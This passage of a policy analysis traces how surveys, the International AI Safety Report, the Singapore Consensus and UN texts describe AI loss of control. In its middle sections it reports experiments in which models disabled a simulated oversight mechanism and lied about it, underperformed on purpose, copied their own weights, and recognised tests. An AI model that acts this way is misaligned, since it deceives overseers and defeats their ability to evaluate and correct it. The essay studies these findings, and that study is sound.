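The largest of them is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and about 15% replied. Of the respondents, 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of that group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

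One of their questions was how likely it was that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10%. Other respondents got a broader question, about future AI advances causing the same result in any way, and their median answer was 5%. These answers are inconsistent, since one route to a disaster can't be more likely than all the routes together. The respondents were evidently giving rough impressions that shifted with the wording, so neither figure is very reliable.

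*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) found less concern. The survey, conducted before ChatGPT came out, asked whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war, and only about a third of respondents agreed.

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a small survey that helps explain the spread in experts' views. The respondents fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. That could mean that learning the arguments persuades people, or that only people who are already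 worried learn them.

The objection is therefore right that researchers disagree widely and that the IDAIS texts give no sign of it. The Venice statement is the most open to this objection, because it says that "experts agree" that AI matching or surpassing human intelligence is likely in the coming decades. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' forecasts and did get a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the individual answers were spread over many years.

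The signatories are not a fringe. Between a third and a half of surveyed AI researchers give at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so "a serious risk" is a fair description of what many in the field believe. The scientists never put a number on the risk themselves, so there is no estimate of theirs to check against the surveys. The survey respondents are also partly self-selected, since 85% of those whom Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply.

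All three surveys came out before the Shanghai statement, and two are from 2023 or earlier, which is old for this field. They can't show how many researchers accept the statement's central claim, that some systems already undermine their makers' control. The test of that claim is whether experiments found the behaviour, not how many researchers agree or who signed the statement.

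## The International AI Safety Report from 2024 to 2026

The Bletchley governments left the phrase "loss of control" out of their declaration, but the scientific report they commissioned has used it as a heading in every edition. The interim report of May 2024, the first full report of January 2025 and the second report of February 2026 therefore all count as "named". The interim report described the risk from existing systems as negligible. The second report described early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape human control, but at levels too low for it to do so.

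### Who writes the report and who answers for it

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024), involved 75 experts. The first full edition involved 96 and the second more than 100, but a much smaller team writes the text. Bengio, as chair, has "ultimate responsibility" for it. In his first foreword, he wrote that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed to give the scientists complete independence. The UK still does much of the organising, since its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

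Governments take part through the advisory panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members for the interim report, and the OECD joined them for the first full report. Many members are professors, but some are officials, such as Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office. The panel helped shape the scope of the interim report and commented on the full draft. Governments approve the summaries of UN climate reports line by line, but the panel does not approve the AI report this way.

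The first two editions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, of any individual contributor or of the governments that supported it. The 2026 edition changed this to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, nobody involved, including Bengio as chair, has to agree with every sentence. This makes it easier for a government to take part, because nominating a panel member does not commit it to the chapter on loss of control. It also makes the chapter poor evidence of what any government accepts.

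The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, all of which the first full report had covered. It justified this focus by citing the Bletchley Declaration, including its reference to issues of control. That reference was vague, but it helped to keep loss of control in the report when some better-documented harms were dropped.

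Ministers from summit host countries contribute forewords, which can be franker than the declarations. In 2024 South Korea's Lee Jong-Ho mentioned the possibility of "autonomous systems exceeding human control". In February 2026 India's Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that "safety and security remain critical priorities" and highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Eighteen days later his government published the New Delhi Declaration, which has no thresholds and does not use the word "safety".

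### The missing American name

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full one. The second report lists 29 countries, the previous 30 without the United States.

The press release for the 2026 report, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is correct only because it counts the EU, the OECD and the UN along with 29 countries. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the number of countries as 29 in a summary on Bengio's website.

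The panel list does not explain the change. It shows that the American government did not put its name to the report, but not that it objected to the chapter on loss of control. Such an objection is plausible, since the head of the American delegation in New Delhi attacked talk of "speculative risks" that same month. But the administration might equally have stayed away because it disliked multilateral projects of this kind, whatever their content.

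American researchers and companies remained involved in the second report. Its writers include people from Stanford, Harvard and MIT, and its reviewers include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. China's government still nominated a panel member, but none of the big Chinese AI companies reviewed the report, whereas Zhipu.ai had reviewed the first.

### Three definitions

| Edition | Loss of control means that | Systems of the time | Range of expert views |
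|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm | The risk "appears negligible" | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider |
| *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | "Not capable of undermining human control" | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe |
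| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" | "Early signs of relevant capabilities", at levels too low for loss of control | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |

The 2024 interim report defines loss of control more broadly than the later reports. Its definition covers both a society that gradually becomes dependent on AI and a system that resists its operators, and it lists pressure to delegate decisions among the causes. The January 2025 report separates passive from active loss of control and spends most of the chapter on the active kind. The 2026 report's chapter mentions the passive kind only in a footnote.

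The new wording on recovery matters when people know how to regain control but doing so would be extremely costly. Suppose a country could remove a runaway system only by switching off all its data centres for a month. This case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition, because there is a clear path to regaining control, but it falls inside the 2026 one, because that path is extremely costly. The executive summary of the second report still uses the older phrase, "no clear path", so an official who reads only the summary will see a different definition from the one in the chapter.

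*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition because it limits emergency planning to catastrophic cases. The paper bases its categories on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible", a sensible distinction for a response plan because responders need to know whether they can still recover. The definition is less useful for detecting problems early, when an event may be alarming but still easy to reverse.

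*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that much of the work on the subject never explains what control is. This criticism fits the 2026 chapter better than the one in the January 2025 report, which defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour if it acts in unwanted ways. The paper also argues that humans can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If a faulty AI system wrecked the software that runs a power grid and then crashed, nobody would control the grid, but no AI system would be operating outside human control. None of the three definitions clearly covers that case.

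### From mathematics to experiments

In 2024 much of the case for concern was mathematical. Researchers had studied idealised AI agents that plan ahead to reach a goal, and found that for many goals such an agent does better if nobody can interfere with it. The January 2025 report gives the example of a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, so preventing a shutdown serves its goal. Gathering resources and interfering with oversight are likewise useful for almost any goal.

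The International AI Safety Report draws only a limited conclusion from these mathematical results, that a very capable system with the wrong goal would tend to undermine control. The results don't show how likely training is to produce such a system. Most of the mathematical models assume that training gives a system a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have a lot of influence over what a system learns. It is also unclear whether today's AI models have "goals" in the sense that the mathematics requires.

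The January 2025 report gives more detail on how training can go wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one study, people had limited time to judge an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from a correct reward. Researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

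Neither example is frightening in itself, but a more capable system could learn to behave well only when someone is watching. The International AI Safety Report compared this to a dog that stays off the sofa only while its owner is at home. It acknowledged that there was little evidence yet about how likely this was in practice. The best new evidence came from tests of OpenAI's o1 model, in which an outside group found the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing goals by evading oversight.

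After the writers finished the report on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a stronger model, o3. Bengio added a note warning that the trend toward stronger models could have "profound implications for AI risks", including loss of control. In October 2025 he began to issue shorter updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. In the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), he wrote that models could now reason step by step and work on their own for longer, and that this created new challenges for "oversight of AI systems themselves".

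*International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. It reported that three leading developers had recently strengthened their safeguards. Concern about misuse was a major reason for such steps in 2025. According to the second report, several companies added protections that year because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

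The second report could draw on many more experiments. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models did worse than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

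These experiments are stronger evidence about what models can do than about what they tend to do, because an instruction to succeed "at all costs" comes close to asking for the bad behaviour. The report acknowledged that researchers had seen only rudimentary forms of this behaviour, in specific laboratory settings, and called for better ways to tell when it might arise naturally.

### What the second report concluded

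Bengio and colleagues found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. To cause one, a system would have to combine several abilities over a long period in the real world, but agents still lost track of long tasks and failed when they met unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing cloud computing companies' identity checks. However, the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

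In both earlier editions, the writers had attributed their judgement on current systems to a "broad consensus". In 2026 they simply stated it.

The most important new finding was that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. As a result, a developer might release a model without discovering that it was dangerous. The report includes an example from an evaluation of o3, in which the model's step-by-step notes mention that the task may be a test of alignment and raise the option of doing badly on purpose.

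This finding weakens the judgement that current systems are not capable enough, because a low score is weaker evidence of low ability if the model may have scored low on purpose. But the judgement does not depend only on tests of dangerous abilities. Agents in 2025 also failed at ordinary long tasks, such as planning and booking travel, where there was no penalty for success and so no obvious reason to hide their ability.

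The International AI Safety Report also changed its account of what a loss of control would take. The 2025 edition named two main factors, whether AI systems develop the necessary capabilities and whether they use them to undermine control. The 2026 edition added a third, the deployment environment, which includes how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach and what it has permission to do. The first two factors concern a model's behaviour, but the third depends on decisions by companies and governments. Regulators can therefore act on it even if nobody can tell what a model is disposed to do.

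The 2026 report also shortened the list of worrying capabilities from ten entries in 2025 to seven, and replaced "scheming" with "oversight evasion". The new term is close to the Seoul ministers' "evade human oversight" and describes behaviour without suggesting that the AI is plotting. The new list leaves out offensive cyber capabilities, although the chapter mentions them elsewhere.

### Which hedges report a disagreement

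All three editions often use words like "some", "may" and "unclear". Some of these hedges are informative. For example, the report says that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", which surveys of AI researchers also show. The 2026 edition explains that people disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

The best hedge in the series is a conditional forecast in the January 2025 report. It says that if AI progress is extremely rapid, systems gaining the capabilities for loss of control within several years cannot be ruled out, but it calls this unlikely otherwise. Readers can check the condition against events. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the trend in the second report, so the case of extremely rapid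 progress now looks more relevant than it did.

Other hedges seem to exist because the text has to represent the views of dozens of people. Both full reports say that "some experts give credence" to outcomes as severe as human extinction. "Some" could mean five people or half the field, and the sentence doesn't indicate whether the writers agree. The reports could have given a figure, because Grace and colleagues' survey had measured how many researchers took such outcomes seriously.

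Bengio is evidently willing to be more direct when he writes alone or with people who share his concerns than in the report. In his note on o3, he wrote that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself" had recently thought out of reach. In Shanghai he signed a statement that some systems already undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

A third kind of hedge comes from the ban on policy recommendations. The International AI Safety Report states that managing loss of control "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties", which is about as close as it can come to telling governments to prepare. The 2026 edition also lists decisions that policymakers face, including whether there should be rules on the access and permissions that AI systems get, but it does not answer that question.

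The interim report and the first full report both mention experts who consider loss of control likely. The second full report, from 2026, groups them with those who only think it likely enough to deserve attention. It is hard to tell whether this change in wording reflects a change in opinion, but an official who reads only the 2026 report could easily conclude that no serious expert expects loss of control. The interim report also had a page at the back for "differing views". The contents pages of the two full reports list nothing similar, so dissenters now depend on the wording of the main text to represent their views.

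### What came after the evidence closed

The second report covers evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement on current systems is a year old. No Key Update appears to have followed. The report predates Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's spring 2026 model, which is much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It also predates the incidents that AI companies disclosed from July 2026 onwards, in which models entered real organisations' systems during tests.

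The evidence on autonomy has become outdated fastest. According to the report, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November 2026, METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. That is a lower standard than "reliably", so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference in standards cannot explain most of the gap. The claim that agents cannot sustain long projects, one of the main reasons for the report's judgement, is now much weaker.

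*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from July 2026, reports that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. It also describes AI agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and "credible fears" among scientists that some systems could soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species.

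The same document still states that current capabilities are "insufficient to allow a loss of control". This statement cites the Safety Report, so it is not independent confirmation. The first Singapore Consensus contains a nearly identical sentence.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore held its first scientific exchange on AI safety on 26 April 2025, with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the priorities they produced for technical research. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, led to the July edition of the Consensus. Bengio, Russell and Zhang helped lead both, so the documents have several contributors in common with the Safety Report and IDAIS.

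Both editions have a section on assessing the risk of loss of control, so both count as "named". Their definition is close to the one in the January 2025 report and explicitly includes passive loss of control. The 2025 edition gives artificial general intelligence as an example of a system people could lose control of. The 2026 edition omits this example, which makes the risk sound less dependent on a future breakthrough.

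Song and colleagues quoted the Safety Report at length on how much experts disagree, and called for better methods to settle the matter. The 2026 section has no such passage on expert disagreement. It acknowledges that assessing this risk is still "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", but argues that researchers can now measure some of the abilities involved, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without help or resist shutdown. It adds that these results do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

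The 2026 edition also gives more space to human decisions and slow change. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, or AI systems might gradually gain economic, cultural and political influence until institutions are no longer accountable to humans. The Safety Report had previously narrowed its focus to active loss of control only.

One research priority that follows from these concerns is developing tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Another is checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems, since people may struggle to understand oversight they have handed to machines. The agenda also calls for clear red lines on behaviour that undermines human control, which the Beijing scientists had tried to set in 2024.

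### Why a research agenda can name the risk

A government that does not believe loss of control is a real risk can still support tests for it, since they might prove the government right. Endorsing a declaration that calls the risk serious would require it to take a side.

The contributors also took part as individuals, and the 2025 edition states that their views do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. The 2026 list includes someone from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, staff of the EU's AI Office, and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba. An Indian official could therefore contribute to a document about loss of control three months after India had published a declaration that did not mention it. The writers updated the text several times in response to participants' comments and aimed for points of "broad consensus", which does not require every participant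 to agree.

Both editions of the report also argue that companies and countries gain from sharing some safety tests and standards, because a serious AI accident anywhere could turn the public against the whole industry. Boeing and Airbus similarly compete for customers but share information about safety, because a crash can frighten passengers away from both. Methods for detecting whether a model evades oversight are well suited to sharing, since they give a rival little commercial advantage.

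It works less well for techniques that draw out more dangerous capabilities, which Song and colleagues acknowledged could be sensitive to share. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research have a similar problem, because the results would show competitors how far a company has got.

A declaration can still include the risk, as Bletchley showed. But including it is easier in a research agenda, which can leave out who should pay, who should stop and who should enforce the rules. Both editions exclude research on AI policy for this reason or a similar one.

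By July 2026 the writers came close to exceeding that limit. They called for stronger incentives and accountability for developers, and for secure ways for outside authorities to learn when a company's internal use of AI crosses a regulatory threshold. They sorted their priorities by policy area "to inform research funding, standards development, and international coordination". The Seoul ministers' promise of frameworks had covered only models that were commercially or publicly available.

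## The UN advisory body and General Assembly texts, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General convened an expert advisory body on AI, which wrote about AI escaping human control in both of its reports. Member states did not raise this risk in the four texts that the General Assembly adopted between March 2024 and August 2025. They asked at most for human oversight and did not suggest that it might fail.

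| Text | Reading | Closest words or passage |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory body's interim report, December 2023 | Named | "rogue AI escaping control" |
| US-led resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Principle only | Human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions |
| China-led resolution 78/311, July 2024 | Silent | "human-centered" AI |
| Advisory body's final report, September 2024 | Named | "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" |
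| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Principle only | "robust human oversight" |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Principle only | Human oversight as a topic for discussion |

The General Assembly texts represent more countries than any summit declaration. The advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. All 118 have a vote in the General Assembly.

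### The interim report of December 2023

The advisory body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. One co-chair was James Manyika of Google. The members included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and Virginia Dignum, who later co-wrote the criticism that the UN scientific panel had presented a company's failure as a technical fault. Members served in a personal capacity, and none had to agree with every point. Their reports are therefore no better evidence of what governments accept than the International AI Safety Report. Unlike the Safety Report, however, they were supposed to recommend policies.

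The members of the UN AI Advisory Body published their first report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after they started work. They mentioned loss of control twice, first in the chapter on risks, after autonomous weapons and police use of facial recognition. There they noted "concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", including the possibility that it could threaten humanity's existence. They did not say who was concerned, and they added that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats.

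The second mention, in a passage on emergencies, is blunter. The members wrote that they could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control and posing still larger risks". The sentence follows a list that includes weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, so "still larger" is a strong claim. Seven weeks earlier, governments at Bletchley had settled for the milder phrase "issues of control". "Rogue" is a poor word, though, because it suggests bad intentions, and a system could escape control without any.

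The members wanted the world to be able to monitor and report this risk and respond to it rapidly. Their table of proposed functions includes a shared emergency capacity with "off-switches". They expected this to take more than 36 months to set up, which meant the end of 2026 at the earliest. They thought reports scanning for new risks could begin within a year.

The interim report also lists excessive trust in AI, the gradual loss of human skills and "technological dependency". These are some of the elements of passive loss of control, but the report does not connect them with control.

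### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The interim report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI grouped risks roughly by cause, such as technical limitations, malicious people and the way humans interact with machines, and then listed them by who or what might be harmed. The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published on 19 September 2024, keeps only the second method.

The members made this choice because they thought that a complete list of AI risks was "a fool's errand" when the technology changes so fast. Asking who is at risk, and where, would produce policies that fit particular people and would also raise the question of who should be accountable. Their categories are individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. A separate box applies the method to children and makes practical proposals, such as assessing an AI system's effects on children and letting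 them help design it.

The method works less well for a risk that comes from the AI system itself. Suppose a hospital loses access to its patient records. A criminal may have used an AI tool to lock them, a faulty AI product may have corrupted them, or an AI agent may have locked them against its operators' instructions. The patients are equally vulnerable in all three cases, so the event appears in the same place on the list. But the hospital needs the police in the first case and a software repair in the second. In the third, it needs to stop the agent, which may be difficult.

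A system that nobody could stop might also threaten everyone, a risk that does not fit easily into a list of vulnerable groups. When the advisory body asked experts which groups they worried about, they most often named the global South and marginalised communities, but a few answered "everyone".

Passive loss of control fits the method better. The final list includes "loss of human autonomy" under individuals, and technological dependency and overuse of AI under the economy. These harms grow as people and institutions come to rely on AI, so it makes sense to ask who relies on it most.

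### Where control appears in the final report

Global Partners Digital, a campaign group that had supported the members' work, noted in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) that the body's principles were the same as in the interim report. But the body's final report treats control differently. Its discussion of risks no longer includes the sentence about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", and the mentions of "rogue AI" and off-switches are gone.

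| Place in the final report | Words | What they concern |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and chapter on global governance | Nobody understands AI "enough to fully control its outputs" | Limits of current knowledge |
| Survey question in the section on risks | "loss of human control over autonomous agents" | Active loss of control |
| List of harms to individuals | "loss of human autonomy" | People's freedom to decide, close to passive loss |
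| Box on security | "kill decisions should not be automated" | Weapons, so it does not count towards the reading |
| Footnote on a future policy dialogue | Bans on "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems" | Active loss of control, as a possible topic of debate |
| Discussion of a future AI agency | "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" | Active loss of control, as a reason to reconsider an agency |

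The final report still barely counts as "named". In it, the advisory body never states as its own view that loss of control is a risk of AI. The body asked other people about loss of control in a survey, and mentioned it as something that might justify stronger measures later.

The members of the advisory body did not discuss artificial general intelligence. They used the word "superintelligence" once, to say that today's systems show no sign of it. They also reported meeting people who feared extinction, and cited the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in a footnote. They replied that they did not know which future was more likely and had focused on near-term matters, "based on science and grounded in fact". That wording is slightly unfair to research on loss of control. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report, which the members cite elsewhere, had assessed that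 research four months earlier.

### The survey of experts

At the advisory body's request, the office of the UN's technology envoy surveyed experts between 13 and 25 May 2024. It received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. Respondents rated, on a scale of one to five, how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months.

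| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control and ownership of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Unintended autonomous action ranked 13th of the 14. Of the respondents, 26% were concerned about it and 16% very concerned, while 14% were not concerned at all. The examples in the question were "loss of human control over autonomous agents" and deceptive or manipulative actions by agents. The office excluded autonomous weapons from this item.

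The survey question covered only the period to November 2025, so an expert who thought that loss of control would be catastrophic in 2035 should still have given it a low score. Disinformation was already widespread in May 2024 and could easily get worse in that time. The ranking therefore does not show that experts thought loss of control a minor issue, and it is compatible with the more worried answers that Grace and colleagues got when they asked about it without such a short time limit.

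The item also covers events of very different severity. An agent that misleads its user about a finished task and an agent that nobody can stop would both count, so it is hard to know what people had in mind when they chose a number.

The office surveyed its own contacts and those of the advisory body, then added people whom respondents recommended. This was a sensible way to reach countries that AI surveys usually miss, but it did not produce a random sample of any profession. Only 127 of the 348 respondents reported technical expertise in training or developing AI, and many of the others worked on policy, law or ethics.

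The differences between regions are more surprising than the ranking. Half of the respondents came from the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. Their average concern about unintended autonomous action was 2.95 out of 5, their lowest for any of the 14 harms, compared with 3.28 for everyone else. Respondents outside the Western group were more concerned about most harms, but this gap was the second largest. These results don't fit the idea, common at the New Delhi summit, that loss of control mainly worries people in rich countries. However, this is only one survey of invited experts, and it is weak evidence of what governments want.

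### Why the body did not propose an agency

The Secretary-General's terms of reference allowed the advisory body to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The members considered recommending one but decided against it.

They gave two main reasons. First, they had found in their consultations that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second reason, raised in feedback on their interim report, was legal. An agency can enforce only rules that states have accepted, so governments would first have to negotiate a treaty. Some of the groups they consulted disagreed and wanted a body with "muscle and teeth".

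The UN advisory body chose proposals that states could realistically carry out within about a year. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

The members also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and states control much of the material. Companies control most AI, and inspectors have no particular metal to look for. The same chapter contains a better comparison, with the 1975 limits on gene splicing, which required stricter containment for riskier experiments and in effect banned those that nobody could be sure of containing. The members thought AI research might one day need a similar red line.

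The advisory body listed three developments that might justify reconsidering the idea of an agency: "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed", systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency might then investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their promises and coordinate emergency responses.

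The members made the risk a condition for the strongest measure they discussed, which gives it more weight than its place at the end of the report suggests. But they did not explain how to recognise such a "prospect" or who would decide that it had arrived, so a government that didn't want an agency could argue that the systems were still controllable.

The advisory body warned that, with AI, waiting for a threat to emerge "may mean that any response will come too late", and proposed that experts keep watch in the meantime. Yet one precedent it cited shows how slowly such institutions grow, since 94 years passed between the Hague Convention of 1899 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

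### The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI governance without a vote on 21 March 2024, while the advisory body was still at work. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text. The resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is mainly about using AI for development and narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not.

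The resolution has "safe" in its title and contains more on risk than the New Delhi Declaration does. Governments encouraged testing before deployment and ways for users to report problems afterwards. They attributed the risks to people's "improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use of AI, and gave examples including discrimination, damage to privacy and unreliable information. Careless design could also lead to a system that escapes control, but the resolution doesn't mention that outcome.

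The passage on human oversight concerns automated decisions. If a computer rejects someone's application for a benefit, for example, a person should be able to review the decision. This protection is useful, but it works only if the reviewer understands the decision and has the power to reverse it. The resolution therefore counts as "principle only".

Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, used stronger language than the resolution when she introduced it. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes her saying that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that undermine political debate, which is misuse rather than a threat of human extinction.

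The second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is about helping developing countries acquire skills, technology and funding. China introduced it, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reports that China's representative stressed that many developing countries were missing out on the benefits of AI.

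Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reported that the resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and calls for AI development to be "human-centered". The Seoul leaders had used almost the same phrase two months earlier. The phrase describes whom AI should benefit and does not ask anyone to oversee a system, so the resolution counts as "silent".

China chose to write its resolution about access to technology, which gave it little reason to cover oversight. It had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's reference to "issues of control" eight months earlier. The difference between the two readings therefore does not show that American and Chinese views on loss of control differed.

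### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, as part of the larger Pact for the Future. The compact covers digital technology in general, including internet access, data and online safety. AI is the last of its five objectives.

Early in the compact, governments recognised that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, some of them "not yet fully known", and that there is a need to "ensure human oversight of technology". In the part on AI, they committed to promoting "robust human oversight" of AI systems. The word "robust" is a small advance because it implies that oversight could be weak, but governments did not explain what might weaken it. A manager might lack the time to check a system's work, or the system might hide its work from the manager. These are very different problems, and the compact could refer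 to either or neither. The compact counts as "principle only".

The compact was more important for its agreement to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, two of the advisory body's seven recommendations. The body's final report had come out only three days before, too late to change the negotiated text, but in their interim report the members had already called for regular expert assessments of AI, similar to those of the UN's climate panel.

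### Resolution 79/325: the panel and the dialogue

It took almost another year to agree on how the two bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, in line with the compact's request for one developing and one developed country. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The table compares the resolution with the advisory body's proposals.

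| | Advisory body's proposal | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the panel | 30 to 50 members | 40 members |
| Selection | Nominations by states and by the experts themselves | Open call; the Secretary-General recommends names and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Main report | Annual survey of capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties | Annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
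| Gaps in governance | Ad hoc reports on new risks or significant gaps | No recommendations on what states should do |
| Military AI | No exclusion in the panel's proposed mandate | Excluded |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year |

Governments kept the basic design but gave themselves more say in who sits on the panel. They also required its conclusions to be "non-prescriptive", a term taken from the UN's climate panel, which can tell governments what will happen at a given level of emissions but not which level to choose. Similarly, the AI panel can describe ways to stop agents from evading oversight but cannot tell states to require them.

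This restriction probably made the panel easier to accept, because a government that opposed international rules could support a body unable to propose any. But the comparison does not show which governments asked for each change, and the absence of a vote means only that no country forced one. Six months later, in New Delhi, the United States openly criticised the dialogue.

The resolution does not name loss of control as a subject for the panel, but the panel's mandate to assess risks is wide enough to include it. The panel devoted its second publication of 2026 to loss of control. The topics governments listed for the dialogue include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open-source models and human oversight. Listing oversight as a topic is the weakest form of "principle only" in the series, since it does not commit anyone to promote oversight.

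### What the non-military limit excludes

The US-led resolution of March 2024 had also been limited to non-military AI. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the China-led resolution does not address military applications either. Diplomats already had a separate forum for autonomous weapons, and countries with large armed forces had little reason to let a panel of outside scientists examine those weapons.

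The limit most obviously excludes weapons that select their own targets. The advisory body had written about these at length and urged states to finish a treaty on them by 2026. The limit also excludes software that helps a commander plan an operation and AI agents that defend military networks. If such an agent stopped obeying its operators, the event would fit the panel's definition of loss of control but fall outside its mandate.

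General-purpose models are harder to classify because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and an army. The panel can study the model's tendency to evade oversight in civilian use, and much of what it learns would presumably apply to the army's copy. But it could not examine how much access the army gave the model, or whether soldiers had time to check the model's decisions. This is a serious gap because the International AI Safety Report treats access and permissions as one of the main factors in loss of control.

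The panel also has no mandate to assess states' use of AI in armed conflict, which raised the second-highest level of concern among the UN's experts in the 2024 survey.

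## The UN scientific panel's two publications of 2026

The UN scientific panel wrote about "loss of control" in both of its 2026 publications, so both count as "named". The first, a preliminary report of 1 July, is a broad survey of AI with only a few sentences on the risk. The second, a brief of 21 September, is entirely about the risk, because AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems. Critics objected that the panel had presented a company's failure as an unsolved question about machines.

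### Loss of control in the preliminary report

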